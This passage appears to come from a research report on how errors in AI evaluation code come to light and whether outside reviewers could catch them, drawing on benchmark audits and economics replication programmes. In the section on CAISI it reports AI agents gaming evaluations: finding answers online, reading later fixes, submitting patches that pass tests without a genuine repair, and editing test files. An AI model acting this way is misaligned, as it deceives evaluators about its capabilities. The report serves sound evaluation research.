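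The denominator in this code is right, although Zhao and colleagues blame it; the program drops the false positives before reaching it. The fault is also narrower than they suggest, because if a picture contains a cat and a dog, the program still counts dog pixels that the model marks as cat. Ignoring some pixels can be legitimate, for example when nobody has labelled part of an image. A reviewer with the formula could see that the score can turn into recall, but would have to ask which pixels the benchmark's makers meant to leave out.

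The same function contains another fault, which a reviewer could find without knowing anything about image segmentation. Users can ask the program to renumber the classes, and it makes the changes one after another in the same array. If a user wants class 1 to become 2 and class 2 to become 3, the first change turns every 1 into a 2, and the second turns every 2 into a 3, including those that were originally 1s. This merges the two classes, and the program continues without raising an error.

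### Summaries that seemed almost perfect

ROUGE-L scores a summary by finding the longest sequence of words that it shares with a reference summary, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. Suppose the reference is "the river flooded the old town" and the model writes "the river flooded part of the town." The longest shared sequence is "the river flooded the town," which contains five of the model's seven words and five of the reference's six. The usual way of combining these two fractions gives a score of 0.77.

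Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which lm_eval reported ROUGE-L scores near 1.0 for Llama-3.1-8B on every summarization task in LongBench, a benchmark of long texts. Such scores would mean that the model had reproduced the reference summaries almost word for word. A user discovered the problem by comparing the scores with published ones. The researchers attribute it to a bug in the calculation but do not identify the faulty line.

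Someone who works with summaries would probably have doubted those high scores at once, because two good summaries of a long document rarely use the same words. A programmer who knows only that ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1 might have thought the model was excellent.

Smaller discrepancies are harder to judge. *CiteBench* (2022), which presents a benchmark for text that cites scientific papers, reports that switching from one ROUGE package to another raised scores by about three points. One package reduced words to their stems by default, so that "flooded" and "floods" could count as a match, and the other did not. Neither package was wrong. An outsider who compares a harness with a second implementation may well find a similar disagreement, and will need the benchmark's documentation to tell whether it is a defect.

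### One quiz, two very different scores

A backend is the software that runs the model for a harness. lm_eval can use several, including Hugging Face's library and a faster one called vLLM. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 with vLLM and 0.070 with the Hugging Face backend. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to incompatible rules for generating replies and for splitting text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes.

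They do not give details, but a small difference in such rules can have a large effect. One backend might stop the model at the end of a line, leaving the reply "Paris." Another might let it continue and generate another quiz question. If the scorer accepts only an exact match, it will mark the second reply wrong even though it contains the correct answer.

Some difference between backends is normal. A reply in *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a discussion on vLLM's forum, explains that the two libraries calculate differently, which causes small numerical differences that usually don't affect a model's quality. Such small differences can hardly explain a drop from 0.615 to 0.070.

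A moderate gap between scores is harder to explain. In a 2024 discussion titled *cannot reproduce gsm8k score with vllm*, a user reported a score of 72.48 on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K with vLLM, while a public leaderboard gave 68.54 for the same model, a difference of about 52 of the 1,319 questions. A leaderboard maintainer replied that they did not know how the two backends differed. The user had also run a newer version of the harness, so the backend may not have been the cause.

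A large gap doesn't prove a defect, either. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports differences of up to nearly 48 percentage points on one leaderboard for the same model in different agent setups, and those setups may all have worked as their developers intended. The TriviaQA case looks like a defect because both backends were supposed to give the same model the same test.

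### A setting that had no effect

COMET is a harness that uses a neural network to score translations. Its `layer_transformation` setting controls how it weights the network's layers when combining them. Softmax gives every layer some weight, while sparsemax can give some layers none. If three layers have raw values of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, and sparsemax gives the first layer 100%.

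Two of COMET's model types accepted the value "sparsemax" but did not pass it on to the shared code that uses it, which therefore fell back on softmax. Zhao and colleagues note that the setting passed the harness's validation and no error appeared. An invented program with the same fault could look like this:

```
class Base:
    def __init__(self, layer_transformation="softmax"):
        self.layer_transformation = layer_transformation

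class Unified(Base):
    def __init__(self, layer_transformation="sparsemax"):
        super().__init__()
```

The last line calls the shared code with empty brackets when it should pass `layer_transformation`. Each class looks reasonable by itself, so a reader has to follow the value from one to the other to see that it gets lost. This takes patience but no knowledge of translation or neural networks. Fagan's 1976 checklist already included a check that a call to another module passes all the parameters it should.

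### Errors found in prompts, replies and databases

Two other studies describe errors that their authors found in their own evaluation code. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested how scores on safety benchmarks change when a model works inside a larger system. In one test of factual recall, two agent frameworks appeared to differ by 48 percentage points. The scorer searched for the letter of the chosen answer with the pattern `\b([A-Z])\b`, which matches any capital letter standing alone. When a reply began "I can determine that...", the scorer took "I" as the answer. One framework tended to produce long replies and the other single letters, so the error mainly affected the first. Restricting the pattern to A to E reduced the gap to 15 points.

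Gringras found the error by comparing raw replies from the two frameworks. An outsider could also have found it by reading the code and asking which English words consist of one capital letter. Asking the same question of the repair reveals a weakness, because the new pattern would still match the first word of a reply that began "A careful reading suggests B".

The study's main scorer already checked that each extracted letter was one of the available answers. Gringras wrote the faulty scorer later, under more time pressure. A reviewer who compared the two would have noticed the missing check, so a project's own code can sometimes serve as the reference.

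The second error affected BBQ, a benchmark of social bias in which "unknown" is often the right answer. The program that loaded the questions left out the answer options, so the models could not choose any of them. As a result, no model chose "unknown" in any of the three frameworks, which looked like strong evidence that the frameworks increased bias. Gringras discovered the omission by reading the exact prompts, and notes that both errors had produced false findings with plausible explanations.

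Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims*, describe a worse case from a 3,700-line harness they had built for AI agents. One part was in Python and another in Go, and a default value in one part hid the verdict that the other had calculated, so the harness recorded every failed script as a success. Unit tests, integration tests and a look at the output all missed the error. The researchers found it only by examining the database in detail.

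The same researchers also suspected a bug when scores on their harness kept stopping at 90.5% of the best published result, but the limit came from a component that the AI model chose every time. An outsider who investigates every odd result will spend some time on false alarms like this.

### Errors that are not in the code

Some harnesses use a language model to judge answers, and 59.6% of those studied by Zhao and colleagues can score answers with a model of some kind. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared such a judge with the built-in scoring of tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. The two agreed only 56.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. The judge's mistakes also leaned in one direction, and that direction depended on the judge model and the information in its prompt. A judge can give poor verdicts even when the code that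 calls it has no defects, so a reviewer has to compare the verdicts with those of people or another reliable scorer.

The computer that runs an evaluation can also affect the score. *Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 200,000 runs on SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks. With the same model and harness, success rates varied with the computing resources given to each task and with the random seed (a number that determines a program's random choices). A reader of the code might notice that a harness sets no seed or has a short time limit, but can only learn how much this changes the score by running the evaluation repeatedly.

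### Sorting defects by what a reviewer needs

Zhao and colleagues sorted problems by cause and workflow stage. The table instead sorts defects by the knowledge needed to see them. This classification is original to this report, relies on brief descriptions of most defects, and has not been tested with real reviewers. Each defect appears under the least demanding requirement that would probably be enough for a competent programmer to see it. From least to most demanding, the requirements are the code alone, a reference document, knowledge of evaluation, knowledge of the subject, and a run of the program.

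| Defect | How it came to light | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| COMET setting has no effect | Not reported | Code alone |
| Renumbering merges two classes | Apparent from the published code | Code alone |
| Scorer reads "I" as an answer | Gringras read raw replies | Code alone |
| Failed scripts count as successes | Gilda and Gilda examined the database | Code alone |
| Overlap score leaves out false positives | A user compared it with another implementation | Reference document |
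| Prompts lack the answer options | Gringras read the prompts | Reference document |
| Summary scores near 1.0 | A user compared them with published results | Evaluation knowledge |
| Wrong reference answer in a benchmark | A specialist or an audit checks the answer | Subject knowledge |
| TriviaQA score depends on the backend | Scores from two backends disagreed | Run of the program |
| Model judge gives biased verdicts | Researchers compared it with other scoring | Run of the program |

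Several of these placements are debatable. The pattern that matches "I" as an answer is easy to understand, but a reviewer who imagines only neat replies such as "Answer: B" will think it works. The harness that recorded failures as successes is in the first group because the contradiction was in its code. But the Python and Go parts may each have looked correct alone, and a reviewer who knew only one of the languages would have seen half of the problem.

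The error in the summary scores could belong in two groups. A reviewer needs only evaluation knowledge to see that the scores are not credible. A reviewer with only the code and the definition of ROUGE-L might also find the faulty calculation, which would make it a reference-document defect, but the published description is too brief to tell. The TriviaQA error must also have a cause in the code. Finding it by reading would require comparing how lm_eval and two large libraries handle text, but running 50 questions on both backends would quickly reveal the gap.

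Another defect in lm_eval was in its BBQ code, which relied on the "unknown" answers always being in the same positions in a list. On a dataset with a different arrangement, it misclassified more than 8,000 answers. A good programmer should be suspicious of fixed positions, but only someone who looks at the dataset can tell that they are wrong. An outsider who had the dataset as a reference document could find this error.

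Only one row of the table describes a defect that takes subject knowledge to see, and that row doesn't come from the harness records. Wrong reference answers belong to the benchmark rather than the software, so even a user who spots one may report it elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues also picked their examples to illustrate particular points, and most of the table consists of errors that somebody found. The number of rows in each group therefore doesn't show how common each kind of defect is.

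### What an outside inspection should reach

Outside reviewers should be able to find the defects in the first two groups if they have the right documents. For the examples here, they need the formula for each metric, the benchmark's paper and data files, and a sample of complete prompts and replies. Without these, they can't detect some defects that would otherwise be easy to spot. Even with them, reviewers may miss defects they are able to detect, as the low detection rates in many inspection experiments show.

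Outsiders can find some defects that require evaluation knowledge if a specialist writes questions that lead them there. For example, a specialist could ask which answer the code scores when a reply contains two. Gringras scored the last valid answer in each reply instead of the first, which raised one model's BBQ score from 76.7% to 93.0%. However, questions drawn from past defects cannot help reviewers find an error that nobody has seen before.

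Neither experts nor outsiders can tell from the harness code whether a biology benchmark contains a wrong answer, whether a model judge is biased, or how much a score changes with the random seed. An expert in AI evaluation may know to ask about a judge's accuracy, but still has to collect the judge's verdicts and check them.

Outsiders can also run the code, and some of the checks that Zhao and colleagues recommend need mainly programming skill. One is to run two independent implementations on the same data and compare the results. Another is to change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect. For the overlap score, a reviewer could mark extra background pixels as cat and confirm that the score falls. For ROUGE-L, the reviewer could pair each summary with the reference for a different document. If the scores stayed near 1.0, the calculation would be wrong.

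The comparison works only if the two implementations are independent. Hugging Face's overlap code lists an earlier project, MMSegmentation, as its source, so a reviewer who compared the two might get the same wrong result from both and conclude that the code was correct. Full runs can also be slow. The user who tried to reproduce the GSM8K score needed more than 15 hours with the leaderboard's version of the harness and about an hour and a half with vLLM. Running a few dozen items would be enough to expose a gap like the one on TriviaQA, but not to establish a difference of four points.

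## Case reports of errors found in AI benchmarks and safety evaluations

Published audits and corrections often record what the writer knew beforehand and what else they checked, which bug reports seldom do. Several from late 2025 and 2026 give enough detail to compare. Most of these concern abilities that worry safety researchers, such as breaking into computer systems or working for hours without supervision.

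### Security auditors check EVMbench's answers

A smart contract is a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain, so a flaw in one can let a thief empty it. EVMbench tests whether AI agents can detect, repair and exploit such flaws, using 120 vulnerabilities from 40 audits. OpenAI released it with the investment firm Paradigm on February 18, 2026. Twelve days later, OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, published a review of the dataset.

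The reviewers knew the benchmark's subject very well, though they had not built the benchmark. Their company reports more than 900 audits and maintains a code library that other developers use, including those of one contract in the benchmark.

OpenZeppelin's first objection to EVMbench was contamination. Most of the vulnerabilities came from public audit contests in 2024 and 2025, and the training data of the best-performing models ran to May or August 2025, so some of the audit reports were probably in that data. EVMbench turned off web access during the test so that models could not look up answers, but they could still reproduce answers memorised in training. OpenZeppelin based its objection on the dates and does not report testing whether any model had memorised a report. An outsider who had learned why the dates matter could compare them without knowing anything about smart contracts.

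To limit this problem, the reviewers then focused on audits from after August 2025. They found four items in these audits that the benchmark classed as high-severity vulnerabilities but that they judged impossible to exploit.

| Vulnerability claimed in the benchmark | Why the reviewers rejected it |
|---|---|
| A user can withdraw from a pool several times before it updates its records | Each withdrawal still reduces the user's balance, and the whole transaction fails if the balance would fall below zero |
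| A signed payment voucher works a second time on another network | The signature is valid for only one network |
| A subtraction goes below zero and produces a huge number | The contract's version of its programming language stops the transaction instead |
| A user can cancel one order twice and collect two refunds | The first cancellation erases the user's address from the order, so the second fails a check |

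Finding some of these errors required less expertise than the reviewers had. For example, before version 0.8 of Solidity, the language of these contracts, subtracting 5 from 3 could wrap round to an enormous positive number. Since then, the program has stopped and undone the transaction. A programmer who had never seen a smart contract could look this up, and could follow the cancelled order by reading patiently. But a newcomer may see no reason to doubt an expert's report of a serious vulnerability. OpenZeppelin recommends that every vulnerability in a benchmark come with a working demonstration, which an outsider could run.

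The reviewers examined only part of the dataset and do not say how many items it contained, so their four findings don't provide an error rate. All four come from one project, Tempo, and the other items may be better or worse. The reviewers list no real vulnerabilities that the benchmark had overlooked, although an agent that found one might get no credit for it. They also don't mention the scoring code, where the audit could have missed a silent error.

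OpenZeppelin develops AI security tools, which gives it a commercial interest in how people test them, but its technical reasons are specific enough for others to check. If all 120 items counted equally, the four false reports would be worth 3.3 percentage points, and a tool that repeated them would outscore an otherwise equal one that correctly ignored them.

### Agents that passed CAISI's tests in unintended ways

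The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. In late 2025 it published the results of searching its own evaluation logs for tasks that agents had solved in ways the evaluators had not intended. A tool based on a language model scanned the logs, and people checked each successful case it flagged.

CAISI divides these cases into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent gets information it would not have in the situation the test is meant to imitate. In grader gaming, the agent passes the scoring program's checks without doing the task.

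| Benchmark | What the agents did | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking challenges) | Found an answer or a walkthrough online | Three by GPT-5, one by o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 software repairs) | Read a later version of the code that contained the repair | Two by o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Wrote code that passed the tests without a genuine repair | Five by o4-mini |
| CVE-Bench (15 tasks in exploiting known vulnerabilities) | Caused the required effect without using the intended vulnerability | Several tasks, at least five models |

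Five tasks out of 498 would change a score by one percentage point. On CVE-Bench, a single task is worth almost seven.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model guessed at an answer on Cybench at least once, and none guessed correctly. Some agents edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scoring system restored the files before grading. A reviewer could confirm that this protection worked by reading only the code that restores the files.

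An outsider could have predicted several of the successful cases. CAISI had left web access on for SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software they needed. A programmer who noticed this and knew that the tasks came from fixes already published online might well have asked whether an agent could look them up. The CVE-Bench scorer checked for an effect, such as a server that had stopped responding, but not for its cause. A reviewer needs no experience with AI to ask what else could produce that effect. CAISI also found a Cybench answer in a configuration file that agents could read, which a text search for each answer would have revealed.

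Deciding which solutions are illegitimate is harder. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, treats a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule. An outside reviewer therefore needs a written statement of that intent. The decision also depends on what people want to learn from the score. An agent that disables a server without using the intended vulnerability has not shown that it can exploit that vulnerability, but the server's owner might still want to know about the attack.

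Because people checked the flagged cases, the counts probably include few false alarms, but CAISI warns that its tool may have missed other cases. The total also depends on the standard used to judge a patch. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reported in March 2026 that the people who maintain the software would reject about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. CAISI was looking only for patches that would clearly fail in the real codebase, whereas a maintainer can reject a working patch for its style. But maintainers also know what their software has to do, so they may notice failures that the tests and outside reviewers would miss.

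NIST describes several earlier discoveries. Users of SWE-bench Verified noticed agents searching a project's version history for later changes to its code. CAISI looked for the same behaviour in its own logs and found that Claude Opus 4 had viewed later changes, though never the official fix for its task. Scale AI, a company that also runs evaluations, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

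Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built impossible versions of common benchmarks, with tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. This let them measure how often models cheated without judging each solution. Some leading models cheated in most cases.

Some of this work has led to corrections in tests of dangerous abilities. CVE-Bench's developers released a new version that closed several loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt the changes.

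### METR's mistaken penalty term

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours.

To calculate it, METR gives a model about 230 tasks, typically eight times each, and fits a curve to the results. The curve's formula is

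*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The program should choose the *h* and *β* that make the observed results most likely. Until March 3, 2026, it also subtracted a penalty of *β*², which favoured shallow curves.

A hypothetical example shows why the penalty changes the horizon. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks. If *β* is 1, the curve through that point falls to 50% at 16 hours. If the penalty reduces *β* to 0.8, the curve through that point falls to 50% at about 22.6 hours. For a weak model that succeeds on 20% of four-minute tasks, the same change lowers the horizon from 60 seconds to about 42. The effect was smaller in the real calculation, which fits all the tasks at once. In a March 2026 note for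 METR, Alexander Barry reports that removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Neither Barry's note nor METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which lists the change as "a modelling error correction," says who noticed the mistake or how. In an interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, Beth Barnes and David Rein of METR explained that the penalty had made little difference while there was plenty of data but began to matter as models approached the limit of the task set. They drew the lesson that researchers should plot their data and look at it, but they did not say who found the mistake either. The case therefore can't count as evidence for outside review or for internal review.

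This case shows that a defect's importance can change while the code stays the same. METR had published time horizons for nearly a year before the correction. A reviewer who found the penalty at the start might have measured its effect on the 50% horizons of that time and recorded it as minor. This is a reason to repeat a review when scores approach the top of a scale, which is still happening. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

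An outsider comparing the program with the formula above could have found the extra penalty term. But statisticians often add such penalties on purpose, so the outsider would have had to ask whether METR meant to include it. METR corrected the program by raising the weight on the rest of the calculation from 10 to 100,000, which made the penalty negligible but left it in the code. Someone who compares the current code with the formula could therefore still mistake the penalty for an error, though it has no practical effect on the result.

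METR's other checks were unlikely to catch the error in the curve fitting, which does not show up in records of agents' work. Barnes and Rein say that staff meet to read these records, and that people try out the tasks before use. These checks revealed tasks that lacked the internet access they needed, and files that had failed to load.

After the correction, Barry examined other choices in the calculation. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. Allowing for errors in the estimates of how long people take to do the tasks might lower them by about 30%, though he could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. None of these choices is a defect, and most of the alternatives stay within the published margins, which are very wide. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A code inspection could have removed the 20% error, but most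 of the uncertainty would have remained.

### Outside reanalyses of METR's results

Several people outside METR have reanalyzed its public data. One of them posted *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* before the March correction. The author knew the statistical methods that examiners use to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty, and applied them to AI models. The post argues that METR's 80% horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed four times in five, were about ten times too long. It does not mention the penalty term, which had made those horizons shorter.

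The author had assumed that METR's figures were for a task of average difficulty for its length, but conceded the point when people from METR explained that they were not. The size of the disagreement remained unexplained. For what appears to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and the author's was about five minutes. A statistician who works with METR got horizons about twice as long as METR's from a similar model.

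The statistician suggested a likely reason. METR had timed people on some tasks but only estimated the times for others, including most of the longest ones. The estimates were much less accurate, but the outside model treated them the same as the measured times. A field in the public data file distinguished the two, but its name was not very clear, and the author admitted to not having looked into how METR had obtained the times. A short overview from METR might have prevented the mistake, though a stronger background in statistics would not have.

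*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human times in more detail, using code written almost entirely by AI. METR averages only successful attempts, and taking failed ones into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, which could affect that rate, because the test required data METR had not released. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data.

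Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always raises its difficulty by the same amount. For the 26 models studied, difficulty hardly rose between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Comparing METR's code with its formula would not expose this weakness.

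In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, another critic checked for contamination and matched 35 of the 46 task groups in one part of METR's original set to entries in METR's public repository. METR's own records listed 11 groups as having public solutions and another ten as having public tasks. Barry gives a lower figure for the later task set, 34 of 228 tasks with public solutions, but he counts individual tasks rather than groups.

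A reviewer who reads the records can find a risk of contamination without learning how much it affects the scores. Barry recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, and most changed by only 5% to 10%. The horizon for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to about seven hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public tasks in AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. An outsider could do this recalculation but might easily report the 40% drop as proof of contamination.

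### A proposal to pay junior researchers

A student who had trouble reproducing several AI safety papers posted a proposal on an online forum for a regular service to check such papers. The student estimated that a junior researcher could determine how solid a paper's results are in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small early-career team could check most of the important papers for about $200,000 a year. The student wrote that one paper was mostly false and that its attractive statistics came from a very specific evaluation setup.

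The replies were sympathetic. One person expected to give at least $100,000 in the first year to an organisation that did this well. Another offered $500 for a single replication, half for an honest attempt and half if the paper failed to replicate, with a third party as judge. This would reward the replicator for finding a failure, so a lot would depend on the judge.

In other replies, one researcher pointed out that papers often replicate only in part, and that whether this matters depends on what the paper claimed. Another asked whether the student had contacted the authors about missing details. An inexperienced replicator may get a different result by making a mistake, and without the authors' help it can be hard to tell whether the error is in the replication or the paper. The student declined to name the faulty paper, so nobody else could check the example. The estimate of 10 to 25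 hours is one person's impression.

These junior researchers would not be fully outsiders, since they work in the field and would have at least some evaluation knowledge. Their task would also differ from an inspection. Rerunning a paper's code and getting the same number shows that the result is repeatable, but a silent error will repeat too. In the arithmetic example, a scorer that splits "1,260" at the comma will report 60% every time. To find the error, the replicator would have to read the scorer, write another one or mark some replies by hand.

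### Why published cases do not give a success rate

People publish audits mainly when they find something. Suppose 100 teams review evaluation code, and 20 find an important error. If 15 of those teams publish and only five of the other 80 do, three quarters of the published reviews will be ones that found an important error, although only one fifth of all the reviews did. The cases here may be even less representative, because critics tend to choose prominent targets that they already suspect.

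The cases also do not test complete outsiders. OpenZeppelin's reviewers had subject knowledge, CAISI's staff were examining their own evaluations, and METR's critics had statistical skill. But a programmer with less knowledge could have found some of the errors these specialists reported, such as the answer in the configuration file and the order that supposedly paid two refunds.

Even that conclusion is drawn with hindsight. Someone reading an account of an error learns which line is faulty and why, while a reviewer starts with thousands of lines, without knowing whether any of them is faulty.

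In tests of dangerous abilities, errors that make a dangerous model look harmless are also less likely to be investigated, because a low score is reassuring. CAISI's loopholes and METR's penalty both made strong models look more capable than they were, and an unexpectedly high score on such a test attracts attention. An outside inspection of all the scoring code, whatever the results, would at least not depend on someone finding the score suspicious.

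## Programmes in which outsiders check scientists' analysis code

Several programmes in the social sciences check the code behind published papers whether or not anyone suspects a mistake. One, run by the Institute for Replication, publishes its reports even when the code is sound. Its reports can therefore be used to calculate how often checkers find errors, unlike a collection of published audits.

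### Research scripts and industrial software

A typical analysis script in economics loads a data file, drops some rows, constructs a few variables, fits a statistical model and prints a table. One or two researchers may write it for a single paper, often without a specification, and perhaps nobody else ever runs it. Customers complained when something failed in IBM's operating systems, but a mistake in an analysis script may only change a number in a table, and readers can't tell from the table that the number is wrong.

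Like scientists' analysis code, evaluation code turns a file of data into a few published figures, and errors in either can change those figures without any visible sign. Suppose an economist's estimate is 1.5 times its standard error, short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require before calling a result statistically significant. A faulty step in the script duplicates every row of the data. The estimate stays the same, but the software counts twice as many observations and divides the standard error by about √2. The ratio rises to 1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.12, and the paper reports a significant effect. Duplicated questions in a benchmark would narrow the error bar around a model's score for the same reason.

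The resemblance is weaker for a popular harness, because its users report many bugs. A harness also has to call a model, which may return different output each time, while an economist's script normally works on a fixed file. The comparison fits best where someone has written a scorer for a single benchmark or paper, as Gringras did under time pressure.

### The Institute for Replication's 110 papers

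The institute, led from the University of Ottawa, organises teams of researchers to check recent papers. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first 110 papers, 79 in economics and 31 in political science. All came out in 2022 or 2023 in 12 leading journals that require authors to share their data and code.

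Members of the institute's board recommended checkers for 27 of the papers. The other 83 reports came from "replication games", one-day events where teams of three to five researchers from the same subfield, such as development economics, each work on a paper. About three weeks beforehand, each team receives a shortlist of around five papers in its subfield and picks one. When asked why they chose their paper, 45% of teams mentioned its methods and 36% mentioned the journal it appeared in. Only 3.6% chose a paper because they doubted its main results.

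The checkers were more junior than the authors. About half were graduate students, and they averaged three years since the doctorate, compared with 11 for the authors. But more than half had already prepared a data and code package for a publication of their own, and they were insiders in most respects other than being new to the particular scripts.

The teams also had far more than a single day, working on each paper for an average of 13 days, with about half taking between five and 20. Any day on which a team did some work counted, whether it worked for one hour or eight. Around 8% of teams took more than 100 days, typically because they had found serious errors and were corresponding with the authors. The average therefore includes time spent dealing with errors after finding them, and the search alone might take less.

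The teams could use the authors' data and code to reproduce the published results of 85% of the papers. Not counting trivial errors such as a missing file path, they found coding errors in 26 papers, about a quarter. These errors appeared in 26% of economics papers and 16% of political science papers, perhaps because economists' scripts tend to be longer.

| Location of the error | Papers affected |
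|---|---|
| Control variables (other factors the analysis allows for) | 10 |
| Sample or observations | 8 |
| Main explanatory variable | 5 |
| Outcome variable | 4 |
| Estimation | 2 |
| Statistical inference | 2 |
| Other | 5 |

Some papers appear in more than one row. The most common type of error has no close equivalent in an evaluation harness, because a harness averages scores without control variables. Errors in the sample are like duplicated or missing test items, and errors in the outcome variable are like a faulty scoring rule.

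### Errors that changed a conclusion

Although a quarter of the papers had errors, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues note that some of these errors left the conclusions intact. They don't count how many changed a conclusion. They describe several errors as major: large numbers of duplicated observations, a missing part of a statistical model, wrong labels for who had received the treatment, and the use of a different model from the one the article reported.

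The recoding exercises give a rough idea of how often an independent check makes a large difference. In each one, a team rewrote the analysis in another statistical program or without looking at the original code. Of the 23 exercises, ten matched the published results, ten differed slightly, and three (13%) differed in a way that affected a main claim. With so few cases, the 95% interval for that percentage runs from about 3% to 34%, and the teams chose which papers to recode.

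Another team ran the original code in a different version of the program R, and about half of the paper's main claims no longer held. R had changed its default way of generating random numbers, which nobody would have found by reading the script.

The institute sends each report to the paper's authors before releasing it, and 95% of those contacted replied. After discussion, authors and checkers still disagreed about 23% of the papers. They disagreed about how much some errors mattered, but never about whether a coding error existed. The final reports therefore seem to have contained few false alarms, although about two thirds of the checkers said talking to the authors improved their reports, for example by clarifying what a variable meant. Outsiders reviewing a harness would need such conversations at least as much.

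Nobody had planted errors in the code, so the number the teams missed is unknown. If teams noticed something wrong in half of the papers that contained an error, about 47% of the papers had one. Fewer than half of the packages included the raw data and all the code that cleaned it, so many teams could not inspect the early steps. IZA, a labour economics institute, reports that for 18% of teams, missing raw data prevented or hindered the recoding of key variables.

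More experienced checkers may have caught more problems. Six groups of the project's own members analysed its results separately, and most found that teams with more coding experience reported lower robustness, meaning that fewer significant results stayed significant when the team made different but reasonable analysis choices. Across all teams, 72% stayed significant. Experienced teams were less likely to have picked a paper because they doubted it, so that kind of selection does not explain the pattern. However, they may have tried harsher alternatives, and robustness does not measure the number of coding errors.

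### Human teams and AI teams

The institute also ran a randomised experiment with 288 researchers in 103 teams, published in 2026 as *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. Some teams worked without AI, some used an AI assistant, and some were told to let the AI do the checking with as little guidance as possible.

In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) found that teams without AI reproduced published results about as often as AI-assisted teams, and both did much better than AI-led teams. Teams without AI also detected significantly more major errors than either of the other groups. AI-assisted teams detected 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led teams.

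Both human and AI-assisted teams were also better than AI-led teams at robustness checks. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found a gap of 25 percentage points for proposing a comprehensive set of checks and 33 points for carrying one out.

The low scores of the AI-led teams are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The results first appeared in 2025, so the teams used models that are well over a year old, and models have since become much better at programming. The title of *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) states a more favourable result, though reproducing a finding is different from noticing that the code behind it is wrong.

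The gap between unaided and AI-assisted teams may be more lasting if it came from how people use help. A team with an assistant might spend its time checking suggestions, or read the code less closely because the assistant has already checked it, but the experiment doesn't establish whether either happened. It also included no outsiders, since every team consisted of researchers. But it shows that a randomised trial with about a hundred teams of checkers is feasible. A similar trial could give the same harness to AI researchers and to programmers from other fields.

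### Checks that the code runs

CODECHECK has the narrower aim of certifying that the code behind a paper works and reproduces the stated output. An independent person runs the code but does not have to decide whether it is correct. The certificate gives authors a reason to supply every file and write clear instructions, but not to look for flaws in the analysis. Since finding errors is not part of the check, the certificates can't be used to estimate an error rate.

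A few economics journals have a similar arrangement, in which data editors run the authors' code before publication and compare the output with the article. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues say that data editors do not look for coding errors.

About 77% of the institute's 110 papers came from journals with such a check, and the teams still found errors in a quarter of the 110. Without separate figures for papers from the other journals, nobody can tell whether the checks removed some errors. They clearly left many in place, as one would expect, because a script that duplicates every row gives the same inflated result each time it is run.

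The checks seem to encourage authors to share working code. The share of papers in these journals with data and code rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–2023. At journals that appointed a data editor during this period, much of the increase came in the first year after the appointment. An outside reviewer who starts with a complete package can spend the first day reading it instead of looking for missing files.

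Running someone else's code takes patience and some training, but people with little standing in a field can do it. *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* (2022) describes a laboratory in which students verify economics articles. A complete outsider could similarly install an evaluation harness, run it on a set of stored replies and check whether it produces the published score. This would reveal a missing setting or an outdated library, but not a silent error in the scorer.

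### Payment for errors at Bern

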